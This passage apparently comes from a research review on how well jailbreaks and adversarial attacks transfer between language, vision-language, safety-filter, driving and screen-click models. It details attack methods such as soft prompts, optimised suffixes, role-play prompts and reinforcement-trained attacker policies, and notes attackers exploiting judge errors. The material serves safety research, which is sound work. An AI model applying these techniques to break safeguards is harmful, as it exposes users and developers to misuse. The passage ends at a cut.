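
For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that a tester feeds into a model in place of words. A soft prompt doesn't correspond to any actual text, so it counts as an attack on the representation. They sorted eight models into three groups. Within each group, the models' representations had the same number of dimensions, so a soft prompt made for one model would fit the others. They optimised 80 vectors on one model to make it comply with harmful requests, then tried them on the rest of its group. A judge model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

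The soft prompts hardly ever made the other models' answers more harmful. The optimisation was erratic, and in some of the five runs per model the soft prompt barely worked on the model it was optimised on. Those runs can't show whether soft prompts transfer, but the soft prompts that did work on their source model also failed on the others.

The theory also predicts that such attacks should succeed when two models arrange their internal numbers in nearly the same way, because θ is then close to zero and most of the harm should transfer. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model a little further on three different datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, and many worked as well on the target as on the source.

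They compared the models' representations of 100 pieces of text using two measures. Cosine similarity, which checks whether two representations point in the same direction, was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for models from different developers. Centred kernel alignment was above 0.99 for the related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for unrelated ones. It compares only how the representations within each model relate to one another, so rotating one model's representations doesn't change the score. Two models could therefore score a perfect 1 and still have the problem in the derivation, so cosine similarity is the better guide here.

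Gupta and colleagues discuss the prediction that attacks on representations might one day transfer widely. It is based on some researchers' argument that the representations of large models are converging as the models grow. Such transfer would require the models' internal numbers to line up, not just agreement on which pictures or sentences are alike. Otherwise, the attacker would have to work out the rotation between two models and correct for it.

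### Pictures in vision-language models

The last set of tests used 16 vision-language models from a public collection called Prismatic. Each has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into a representation, and a language model, which writes the answer. A small network between them, called a projector, converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The 16 models combine several encoders with several language models.

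Gupta and colleagues first attacked the models with text alone. They optimised a string of characters on two models at a time, using 25 harmful requests, then tested it on the other 14 by appending it to different harmful requests. A single string's success rate ranged from 0% on some targets to 100% on others. Strings seemed to transfer better to targets with the same language model as the source, while the choice of vision encoder made little or no difference.

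Image jailbreaks had failed on models from the same collection. This is hard for the theory to explain, because a picture is an input and every model receives the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues reply that, for the language model, an altered picture acts more like a change to the representation than a change to the input. Text reaches the language model as text, but a picture reaches it through a projector, and each vision-language model has its own projector.

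They checked this first by feeding 100 ordinary pictures to the models and comparing the representations just after the projector. No two models had similar representations at that point, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model did. They then skipped the projector and directly optimised the numbers that enter the language model. These jailbreaks did transfer, so the projectors seem to stop the image jailbreaks from transferring. An attacker can't make much use of this, because a user of a vision-language model supplies a picture and can't set the projector's output.

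The second check is good evidence about the Prismatic models, but the general rule is now less clear. Gupta and colleagues already knew that image jailbreaks had failed to transfer when they classified pictures as attacks on the representation, and a theory is hard to refute if its proponents can reclassify attacks after seeing the results. A safer version of the rule is that an attack transfers when both models process the altered data in much the same way, wherever the attacker made the change. This still leaves unexplained the failures that Rando and colleagues found in models that handle pictures and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suggest that those models also represent pictures too differently from one another for attacks to transfer, but they did not test this.

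Other researchers have made harmful images that do transfer between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues list several ways these differ from the images that failed to transfer. Some change what the image means to a viewer instead of adding faint noise. Some only make a model produce toxic text, which is easier than making it obey any request. Others work for only one particular request. Nobody has established which of these differences matters most. The failures are therefore best taken as a result about one very ambitious attack, a faint pattern meant to make many models comply with any request. They don't show that images made to attack one model are harmless on others.

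### Safety filters, driving planners and screen clicks

Several studies from 2026 tested attacks that alter image pixels on systems built for practical tasks. Most of the attacks transferred poorly.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked safety filters, separate models that screen users' pictures and text before the main model receives them. The attack alters a harmless picture so that the filter's vision encoder represents it like a collection of unsafe pictures, and so that the filter labels it unsafe. Someone could post altered photographs of pets or landscapes online, and the filter would block people who later used them in ordinary requests.

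In a test of four filters, pictures altered to target one filter succeeded against it 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but succeeded against the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Retention was therefore below 5% for every pair. The lift is even smaller, because the filters also rejected up to 0.4% of the unaltered pictures.

The perturbed images were fairly robust. In a separate test on one filter, their success rate was 78.4% when unaltered, 71.2% after compression and 61.4% after smoothing. They also worked with requests that Shi and colleagues had not used when making them. An attack can withstand changes to the image and the request and still fail on another model. Shi and colleagues attribute this failure to transfer to the filters' different vision encoders, which fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation.

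But Shi and colleagues weren't trying to make the attack transfer. They count low transfer as an advantage because they imagine an attacker who runs a competing service and would rather not disrupt its own filter. An attacker who wanted transfer would probably build the pictures using several filters at once. The study also tested only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether pictures that get unsafe content past one filter would also get past another.

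Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners for self-driving cars. Each planner turns camera images into a map-like view from above, scores a fixed list of possible routes and picks the one with the highest score. Three belong to the GTRS family, and the fourth is DiffusionDrive. For each planner, they made one pattern to add to every camera frame, then tried that pattern unchanged on the other three planners.

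They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners and partial transfer within GTRS, but they give figures only for GTRS. They count an attack as successful if it lowers a planner's driving score at all, and by that standard transfers within GTRS succeeded 100% of the time. But the transferred patterns lowered scores much less than patterns made on the target planner. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pattern made on GTRS-DP lowered the score of GTRS-Dense by 0.086, about 30% of the 0.29 drop caused by a pattern made on GTRS-Dense itself. In the other direction, the transferred pattern lowered the score by 0.067, about 9% of the 0.78 drop caused by the direct one.

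The GTRS planners share a vision network and a way of preparing images, and Bouzidi and colleagues think this is why anything transferred at all. DiffusionDrive uses a different vision network and shrinks the camera images to half the width and height that GTRS uses. The shrinking could explain part of the failure, since it can destroy a fine pattern before the image reaches the network. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that attackers could vary the image size while making the pattern, and build it on several planners together, but did not try either.

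Bouzidi and colleagues easily broke all four planners when they ran the attack on each one directly. The method transferred between the families even though the patterns didn't, perhaps because every planner picks a route by score alone, with no separate safety check afterwards.

The third study, *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026), allows a direct comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks. It attacks two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates to click. The untargeted attack alters the screenshot so that the click misses the correct button or field. The targeted attack makes the click land on a different button or field that the attacker has chosen, such as a checkout button.

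| Attack | Source and target | Success after transfer | Success when made on the target | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | OS-Atlas to UGround | 17.0% | 72.9% | 23% |
| Untargeted | UGround to OS-Atlas | 38.6% | 75.1% | 51% |
| Targeted | OS-Atlas to UGround | 3.4% | 62.7% | 5% |
| Targeted | UGround to OS-Atlas | 8.7% | 44.9% | 19% |

Targeted attacks are harder even on the model they are made for, so lower raw success on other models was expected. Retention corrects for this, but targeted attacks still transfer much less well in both directions. An untargeted attack works if the target model's click misses the button in any way, while an attack that redirects the click to the checkout button needs the target model to go wrong in almost the same way as the source. The image jailbreaks that failed to transfer were similarly demanding, because they had to make a model comply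 with any request.

Ran and Zhao also tried an older attack, which alters the screenshot to move the model's representation of it as far as possible from the original. They call this a representation attack, but it changes pixels, so in Gupta and colleagues' terms it is an attack on the input. On UGround it succeeded 42.2% of the time, far less often than the new untargeted attack. When they moved the altered screenshots from UGround to OS-Atlas, the older attack succeeded 54.7% of the time, which was 94% of its success rate when made on OS-Atlas directly. The new attack succeeded 38.6% of the time. From OS-Atlas to UGround, the older attack did slightly worse than the new one, and two models are too few to say why. A tester who had compared the attacks only on UGround would still have chosen the less effective one to transfer to OS-Atlas.

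## Jailbreak prompts between language models

Gupta and colleagues expected jailbreak prompts to transfer better than image jailbreaks, because every language model receives the same words. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues built attacks using small open models and found that they also worked on closed ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people came to believe that jailbreaks transfer easily as a result. Later tests on more models found that this kind of attack often doesn't transfer, and that jailbreaks written in ordinary language transfer more often.

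### The 2023 suffixes

Zou and colleagues added a short string of apparently meaningless text, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Their program started with filler text and repeatedly swapped pieces of it, using the model's weights to find swaps that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. They optimised suffixes on up to four open Vicuna and Guanaco chatbots at once, then tried them on other models.

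In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) built new suffixes on three of the same groups of source models and tested them on 13 open models. They measured lift over the plain request and counted negative values as zero. The suffixes transferred to a few models, such as Koala and MPT, but the average lift was close to zero on the two Llama 2, two Gemma and two Starling models.

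Developers had trained those six models with preference optimisation, which rewards a model for the better of several answers, and had mostly trained the other seven to copy good answers. Meade and colleagues got similar results with two other ways of building attacks, one of which produces readable text.

They don't dispute what Zou and colleagues observed. When they copied the 2023 set-up, including a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, they got similar success rates on the four open models both groups tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched by then. They think their conclusion differs mainly because they tested more models, including several with stricter safety training.

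Suffixes built on the strict models didn't transfer consistently either, even between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. But many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source model. Those built on the larger Llama 2 had an average lift on that model of only four percentage points, or one request out of 25, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. The suffixes built on Vicuna are more informative, because Meade and colleagues found Vicuna easy to jailbreak, yet these suffixes still failed on the strict models.

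### Predicting transfer from similarity

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) looked for a way to predict which jailbreaks will transfer between which models. Their experiments, which they had already described in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights.

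The study's 10,329 prompts combine 313 harmful requests with 33 types of jailbreak, all taken from an existing benchmark. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million answers in all. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success depends on the highest score, with a threshold of 0.5.

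Angell and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, so "source" here means only the model whose results they used to make a prediction. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target (20 × 19).

To measure how similar two models are, they used 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded each model's representation of every instruction, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they then listed the 100 others whose representations were closest to it. If G is the full set of neighbour links in one model and G′ the set in the other, the similarity is

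|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose two models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction. Together they name 140 different neighbours, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two models that arranged the instructions at random would agree on about one neighbour in 100 and score about 0.005.

Like centred kernel alignment, this score ignores rotations. That matters less for jailbreak prompts than for attacks on the representation, because a rotation doesn't change how a model responds to words.

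Angell and colleagues measured prediction with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not predict success on the target, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the 380 ordered pairs give only 190 different values.

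They found no pair of highly similar models with a low AUROC. Dissimilar pairs varied, and some predicted each other well. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but there are only six of those (15 pairs), and three are versions of the same 70-billion-weight Llama.

AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If only 20 prompts in 10,000 work on the target model, but all 20 were among the strongest on the source model, the AUROC is close to 1. The result is therefore compatible with the low replay rates that Mitra found between generations of Gemma.

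The AUROC can also be high because some requests are milder than others and some jailbreaks work better on almost every model, so any source would predict any target to some extent. Comparing each source's predictions with those based on a prompt's average strength across all the other models would show how much similarity adds.

At Angell's talk, a listener raised a problem with using harmless instructions. A model would represent them almost identically just before and just after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only after it. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible, but replied that harmless instructions make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence.

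### Making one model imitate another

Similar models often come from the same developer and may share training data, so something other than similarity could explain why they fail on the same prompts. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make two models more similar and see whether transfer between them also increased.

They trained a student model to reproduce the answers that the target model, called the teacher, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. This kind of training can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, so the training data also included 5,120 refusals that the student had written in response to such requests. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request or a jailbreak.

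The experiment used three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when a Qwen model with 14 billion weights imitated a Gemma model with 27 billion. This means the share of neighbours the two models agreed on rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

The measure of transfer was the average of the highest scores on the teacher for prompts that were strong on the student. This average rose for all three pairs, at every threshold used to define a strong prompt.

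The teacher didn't change during the experiment, so none of the 10,329 prompts became more effective against it. Training changed which prompts counted as strong on the student. For example, Angell reported that a role-play prompt casting the model as an amoral adviser had a strength of almost 0.9 on a Qwen student, while the student's Llama teacher resisted it. After training, which didn't include that prompt, the student resisted it much more. When such a prompt drops off the list of strong ones, the average score of the remaining prompts on the teacher rises. The experiment therefore shows that imitation made the student a better guide to which prompts work on the teacher.

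In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues optimised new attack suffixes on each student before and after the imitation training. The suffixes made after training transferred better. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest pair and about 50% or more for the larger pairs.

Greater similarity may not be the only reason transfer increased. Training on the 5,120 refusals could also have made the students stricter, and attacks that break a stricter model may transfer better for that reason alone. Training a student on the same refusals but with its own harmless answers, or a third model's, would help separate the two effects. Another listener suggested that any further training might have changed the student's robustness, and Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* claimed in an earlier abstract that imitation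 "causally" increases transfer. The final abstract uses "systematically" instead, which better fits evidence from three pairs of models.

### Role-play and ciphers

Angell and colleagues found that role-play prompts transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of a request, for example by encoding it or removing the vowels. Their role-play group includes fictional scenes as well as requests that another model has reworded to appeal to authority or to an educational purpose.

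They argue that role-play relies on what models have in common. These models all learned from large amounts of ordinary prose, so they represent a story or an appeal to an expert in similar ways. A cipher depends more on the particular model, which must be able to read the disguised request and have safety training that missed that disguise. In an example from Angell's talk, a model misunderstood a request written without vowels and gave a harmless answer. A cipher can therefore fail either because the target is safe or because it is too weak to read the request.

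Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their classification of jailbreaks. They class ciphers as attacks on weaknesses that vary by model, and say that persuasion and role-play exploit a general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions.

Role-play prompts may transfer better partly because they are stronger. They were the most successful type overall, and strong prompts of any type transfer better. But not every role-play prompt transfers widely. According to Angell, the one about the amoral adviser worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. Optimised suffixes and ciphers both transferred less than role-play prompts.

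### Pushing a request away from refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what a suffix does inside a model. They relied on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a direction in a model's representations, v, largely controls refusal. v is calculated by averaging the model's representations of many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding v to the representation of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, and subtracting v from the representation of a harmful request makes refusal less likely.

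Let a be the representation of a harmful request, and a′ the representation of the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues measured

alignment = a · v

push = a · v − a′ · v.

Alignment measures how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction, and push measures how much the suffix reduces that activation. Sideways shift measures how far the suffix moves the representation at right angles to the refusal direction.

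In a two-dimensional example, let v = (1, 0) and suppose the model represents a request as (5, 1), so its alignment is 5. If a suffix moves the representation to (2, 5), the push is 3 and the sideways shift is 4. The model is less likely to refuse because the alignment has fallen from 5 to 2, and only alignment affects refusal in this example.

Ball and colleagues used four models with between 1 billion and 13 billion weights. For each model, they optimised 100 suffixes on each of 100 harmful requests, 10,000 in total. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of their results are therefore about transfer from one request to another within the same model.

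They fitted a statistical model that predicts success from all three measures. The first three rows of the table give the change in the log-odds of success when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their average. The last row gives the share of the variation in success that the measures and their interactions explain.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
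| Alignment of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push of the suffix | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

A coefficient of 3.05 means that increasing a suffix's push by one standard deviation multiplies its odds of working on Qwen by about 21, which raises a 1% chance to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises a 1% chance to only about 3%, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

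Requests with higher alignment were harder to jailbreak, most clearly on Vicuna. When Ball and colleagues analyzed alignment alone, its effect was significant only on that model. A likely reason it was not significant on the others is that high alignment can also drop further, so the same suffix may lower it more, which partly offsets the added resistance unless the analysis separates the two effects. The sideways shift had smaller effects, and their sign varied between models.

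How similar a new request was in meaning to the one a suffix was made for explained less than 5% of the variation in the suffix's success on every model. This makes sense if the suffix acts mainly on refusal, which is common to all harmful topics. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for and worked on others. Meade and colleagues similarly found that, on the models they could break, suffixes optimised on one set of requests also worked on hate speech and other topics outside that set.

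The push is more useful for explaining how a suffix works than for predicting which suffix will work. Ball and colleagues could measure it only by adding the suffix and reading the model's representations, and at that point they could have read the model's answer to see whether the suffix worked. An attacker with only black-box access to a closed model can't measure the push in that model.

### From stricter models to laxer ones

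Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, the stricter model, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, alignment and push predicted success much as they did within Qwen. For transfer from Qwen to Llama, there were too few successes to find any significant effect.

The push may explain the asymmetry. For example, a strict model might stop refusing only at a push of 6, and a lax one at 3. A search on the strict model would then keep only suffixes that push by at least 6, while a search on the lax model would also keep those that push by 3 or 4. If each suffix pushes both models by about the same amount, every suffix found on the strict model will work on the lax one, but many found on the lax model will fail on the strict one.

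Ball and colleagues didn't test whether suffixes push the two models by similar amounts. Qwen was also the easiest of their four models to break with its own suffixes, so part of the asymmetry is just due to Qwen being a weak target. The wide transfer of attacks from Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt-injection competition is better evidence.

A strict source is useful only if the search succeeds there, which it often didn't when Meade and colleagues built suffixes on strict models.

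### Small models as a screen for large ones

Testers and attackers often develop prompts on a small model because it is cheap to run. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) used an evolutionary search on GPT-4o-mini to find role-play prompts, then applied them unchanged to larger models. One prompt cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. However, these figures are based only on refusals, a measure that greatly overstated transfer in the first version of Mitra's study.

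A tester with 10,000 prompts could also screen them by running them all on a small model and sending only the strongest few hundred to a large one. The AUROC that Angell and colleagues used measures how well such a screen would rank the prompts. But they averaged the results for predicting large models from small ones and small models from large ones, so their results don't show whether both directions work equally well. Screening probably works worst for ciphers, because a prompt that the small model can't decode will score low even if the large model could read and answer it.

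The screen also needs several answers to each prompt. When Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from a model, the scores for nearly one prompt in five included both the lowest possible and the highest. A tester who sampled only one answer could easily discard such a prompt. Angell now thinks even ten answers are far too few to catch rare failures.

Size seems to matter less than strictness. In the test by Ball and colleagues, suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2, the stricter source, to the Qwen model than in the other direction, although Llama 3.2 has 1 billion weights and the Qwen model has 3 billion. The two sizes of Llama 2 shared almost no working suffixes, although both came from the same developer.

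Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks transfer better from larger source models. The imitation experiment had its biggest effect when a 14-billion-weight student copied a 27-billion-weight teacher, and Angell thinks the student's size probably matters more than the teacher's. But both sizes increased together across the three pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When a smaller Llama imitated a larger one, their similarity hardly changed. Angell and colleagues suggest that the similarity had already reached the limit of what the smaller model could represent.

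### How the two explanations fit together

Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to the similarity between two models, while Ball and colleagues attribute it to how far a suffix shifts a model's internal state along one direction. These explanations are compatible, because if two models represent requests similarly, a prompt that makes a harmful request look harmless to one will probably do the same to the other. Both groups also found that stronger attacks transfer better, although Angell and colleagues measured strength by the harmfulness of the answers and Ball and colleagues by the size of the shift. Nobody has yet tested the link between the two explanations by checking whether a suffix shifts similar models by similar amounts.

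The two studies may describe different kinds of attack. Ball and colleagues studied only suffixes, while role-play prompts transferred best in the other study. Angell suspects that there are several mechanisms, and that role-play exploits a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), however, found that jailbreaks with quite different wording shifted a model's representations in similar directions, and that the shift from one type could be used to reduce the success of others.

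The role of safety training is harder to explain. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in a model's representations that stronger safety training can't fix, and they recommend filters outside the model. But Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model to copy the answers of the finished Llama 2 chatbot, and the copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original. Suffixes optimised for 100 steps had a lift of at least 40 percentage points on the copy and zero on the original. The two models differed this much in their resistance to attack even though their representations of harmless instructions were probably alike, since they started from the same base and gave similar answers. Nobody measured those representations, however.

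Preference optimisation may account for that difference, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. When Meade and colleagues used it on a model with 1.3 billion weights, suffixes broke that model as quickly as they broke a version trained only to copy examples. They suspect the model was too small or had too little training data.

Neither explanation covers what developers do once they know about an attack, such as training the next model on the old prompts or adding a filter.

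## Trained attackers on new and stronger models

Stored prompts stop working once a developer patches the weakness they relied on, but a trained attacker policy can still write new ones. How well it works on a new model depends heavily on which models it was trained against and how strong the new model is.

### How an attacker learns

Testers usually train attackers by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting a museum's chatbot to quote a price in dollars, and writes an attack. The target answers, and a judge scores the answer, often as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm uses this score to update the attacker, while the target usually stays the same.

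In *Climbing the Hill*, Chenlong Yin and colleagues describe a common way to calculate the update. The attacker writes a group of K attacks for the same goal, and the algorithm compares each attack's reward r with the group's average r̄:

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose two of eight attacks succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets an A of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, A is zero for all of them, and the attacker learns nothing.

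If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

For groups of eight, this is 83% when s is 20%, but only 0.8% when s is 0.1%. An attacker therefore learns very slowly from a target it almost never breaks.

Conversations need a more elaborate reward, because a harmless opening question may be what makes a later message succeed. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, trained one policy to choose an approach for each turn and another to write the message. The first policy's reward for a turn is

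R(reply) − R(message) + γV,

where R is the probability that a judge model gives to a text being unsafe, V is the estimated value of the rest of the conversation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The policy does best when its own messages look harmless and the target's replies don't.

The attacker learns to satisfy the judge, even where the judge is wrong. In one of OpenAI's training tasks for GPT-Red, a rule barred the target from using emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this. An attack that exploits a judge's error could also appear to transfer very well, because it would work on any target that the same judge scores.

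One precaution is to score the results with a judge that didn't supply the reward. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) did this for TRACE, its method for training attackers to jailbreak models over several turns. One version of the attacker succeeded 87.1% of the time according to the judge used in training, 86.0% according to a second judge and 77.7% according to a third, which applied a stricter standard. Most of its success therefore didn't depend on using the original judge.

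### What a policy can learn

Unlike a stored prompt, a policy can adjust its messages to the target's replies. This is useful because the best approach differs between models. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that probes each target before choosing how to attack it. One of its attack types aims to elicit insecure code, and another unsafe explanations. Attacks aimed at explanations did better on Llama 3.1 (85.0% against 57.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.0% against 31.5%), but attacks aimed at code did better on Amazon's Nova Pro (77.5% against 44.5%). A tester who assumed from the first two models that explanations were the better target would choose badly on Nova Pro, but would avoid this mistake by trying both attack types first.

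Attacker models have some of this ability to adapt without training. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to a target, and had it either make independent attempts or read the target's reply before trying again. It broke the target in more cases when it could read the replies, especially with a large number of queries. A trained attacker should therefore be compared with an untrained one that can also read the replies.

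As in the museum example, replaying a trained attacker's prompts can understate the attacker's ability. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attacker that keeps updating its weights while it attacks a single target. Its final prompts for 200 harmful requests succeeded between 7.5% and 29.0% of the time when replayed on other models. Prompts from a control attacker, which had the same number of attempts but fixed weights, succeeded between 7.5% and 24.5% of the time. Adapting to one target therefore didn't make the prompts less transferable. But the study replayed only the prompts, so it doesn't show how the updated attacker would do on a new model.

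### Choosing from a library of tactics

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* tests the attacker itself. Jesse Zymet and colleagues at Capital One trained a very small policy, a network with about 2,200 weights, to choose what a larger model, Mixtral, should write.

The policy draws on a library of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. In each round, a program assembles 500 random request-tactic pairs, and the policy picks one. Mixtral turns the pair into an attack, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded. The network then updates its estimates of which pairs work.

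This kind of policy, called a contextual bandit, has to use the pairs that seem to work while still trying others. For each pair, the network calculates an expected success and an uncertainty. The policy then draws a random score for each pair from a normal distribution, with the expected success as the mean and the uncertainty as the standard deviation, and picks the pair with the highest score.

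Suppose one pair has an expected success of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a second pair has an expected success of 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The second pair gets the higher score about 37% of the time, so the policy keeps testing it. If both uncertainties were ten times smaller, this would happen about once in 2,000 rounds. Zymet and colleagues trained an exploratory policy with large uncertainties and an exploitative policy with small ones.

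They trained both kinds on Mistral-7B and on the stricter Llama-3-70B, for 10,000 rounds each. They then ran each policy on the other model for 5,000 rounds without retraining. The table compares the results with random choice from the same library.

| Policy | Source and target | Random choice | Trained on the target | Transferred | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | Llama-3 to Mistral | 25.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% | 98% |
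| Exploitative | Mistral to Llama-3 | 8.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% | 56% |
| Exploratory | Llama-3 to Mistral | 25.2% | 36.3% | 31.2% | 86% |
| Exploratory | Mistral to Llama-3 | 8.8% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 119% |

All four transferred policies beat random choice. But random choice would itself score 44% retention on Mistral and 20% on Llama-3 relative to the exploitative policies, so it helps to look at how much of the gain over random choice survived transfer. From Llama-3 to Mistral, the exploitative policy kept 30.3 of a possible 31.5 percentage points, or 96%. From Mistral to Llama-3, it kept 16.6 of 36.2 points, or 46%.

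Zymet and colleagues are more hopeful about transfer to stricter models. The exploitative policy trained on Mistral did 2.9 times as well as random choice on Llama-3, while the one trained on Llama-3 did only 2.2 times as well on Mistral. They suggest that training on an easy target can uncover weaknesses in a harder one. It can, but the multiple is higher on Llama-3 mostly because random choice so rarely works there.

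Retention reached 119% because the transferred policy had finished training before the first round. The success rate for a policy trained on the target is an average over its whole training run, including the early rounds when it was still untrained. All four retention figures are probably too high for this reason, and a fairer test would compare two policies that had both finished training.

It is also unclear how much the policies learned about jailbreaking. They could choose their own requests, so they may partly have learned which topics models answer most readily. On Llama-3, the requests in the exploitative policy's successful attacks had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for randomly chosen requests. The policy narrowed its range of tactics much less. Zymet and colleagues infer that the models guard against certain kinds of request more than against certain tactics.

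In another test, they fixed the requests and let the policy choose only the tactic. A policy trained on Llama-3 succeeded on 93.4% of 400 requests, but it had up to 150 attempts at each, so even weak tactics would often have worked at least once. They didn't repeat this test with a transferred policy.

### One training target or several

TRACE's attackers have to succeed with assigned requests. Each attacker is a language model with 3 billion parameters that holds conversations of up to five turns. TRACE trained a separate attacker against each of three open models, and one more against two of those models together. The table gives their average success rates on a single attempt across three sets of harmful requests.

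| Attacker trained against | Success on Qwen2.5-7B | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 43.0% | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 42.9% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5% | 80.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 51.2% | 78.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6% | 84.3% | 87.4% |

Qwen is the easiest of the three models to break. Attackers trained on either of the other two did 95% to 96% as well on Qwen as the attacker trained on it. The attacker trained on Qwen did only 53% to 54% as well on the other two models as the attackers trained on them. Every transferred attacker still beat the untrained one by at least 18 points.

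*Not All Turns Matter* concludes that an attacker transfers better when it is trained against several models. The attacker trained on both gpt-oss and Llama succeeded 89.6% of the time on Qwen, the only model it hadn't seen. Attackers trained on just one of the two averaged about 70% on their unseen models, but those included a stricter model as well as Qwen. On Qwen alone, adding the second training target raised success by only about three points. Success rose more on Llama, from 78.4% to 87.4%, but Llama was one of the training targets.

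According to the study, transfer from Qwen was poor because the model's weak safety training gives the attacker less to learn from. The reward probably contributed too. TRACE's reward can include a penalty for messages that provoke a refusal. In a separate comparison, this penalty raised an attacker's success on Qwen from 88.5% to 92.1% but cut its success on gpt-oss from 66.2% to 41.4%. For an attacker trained on Google's open model Gemma 3, the penalty raised success on Gemma from 76.5% to 83.9% but cut success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70.2% to 31.2%.

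The penalty may teach an attacker exactly where one model starts to refuse, which is of little use on a model that starts refusing at a different point. In the table, the Qwen attacker's scores on Qwen are identical to those of the version trained with the penalty, so at least part of its poor transfer may come from the reward rather than from Qwen. A tester who chose the reward only by success on the training target would have ended up with the less transferable attacker.

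TRACE's attackers also worked on larger models related to the ones they were trained on. On the HarmBench requests, the attacker trained on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded 87.8% of the time against that model, and 70.7%, 67.3% and 64.2% of the time against the versions with 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. The attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 75.5% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and 71.1% against GPT-4o. Retention can't be calculated because TRACE trained no attackers directly on these larger models.

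### GPT-Red

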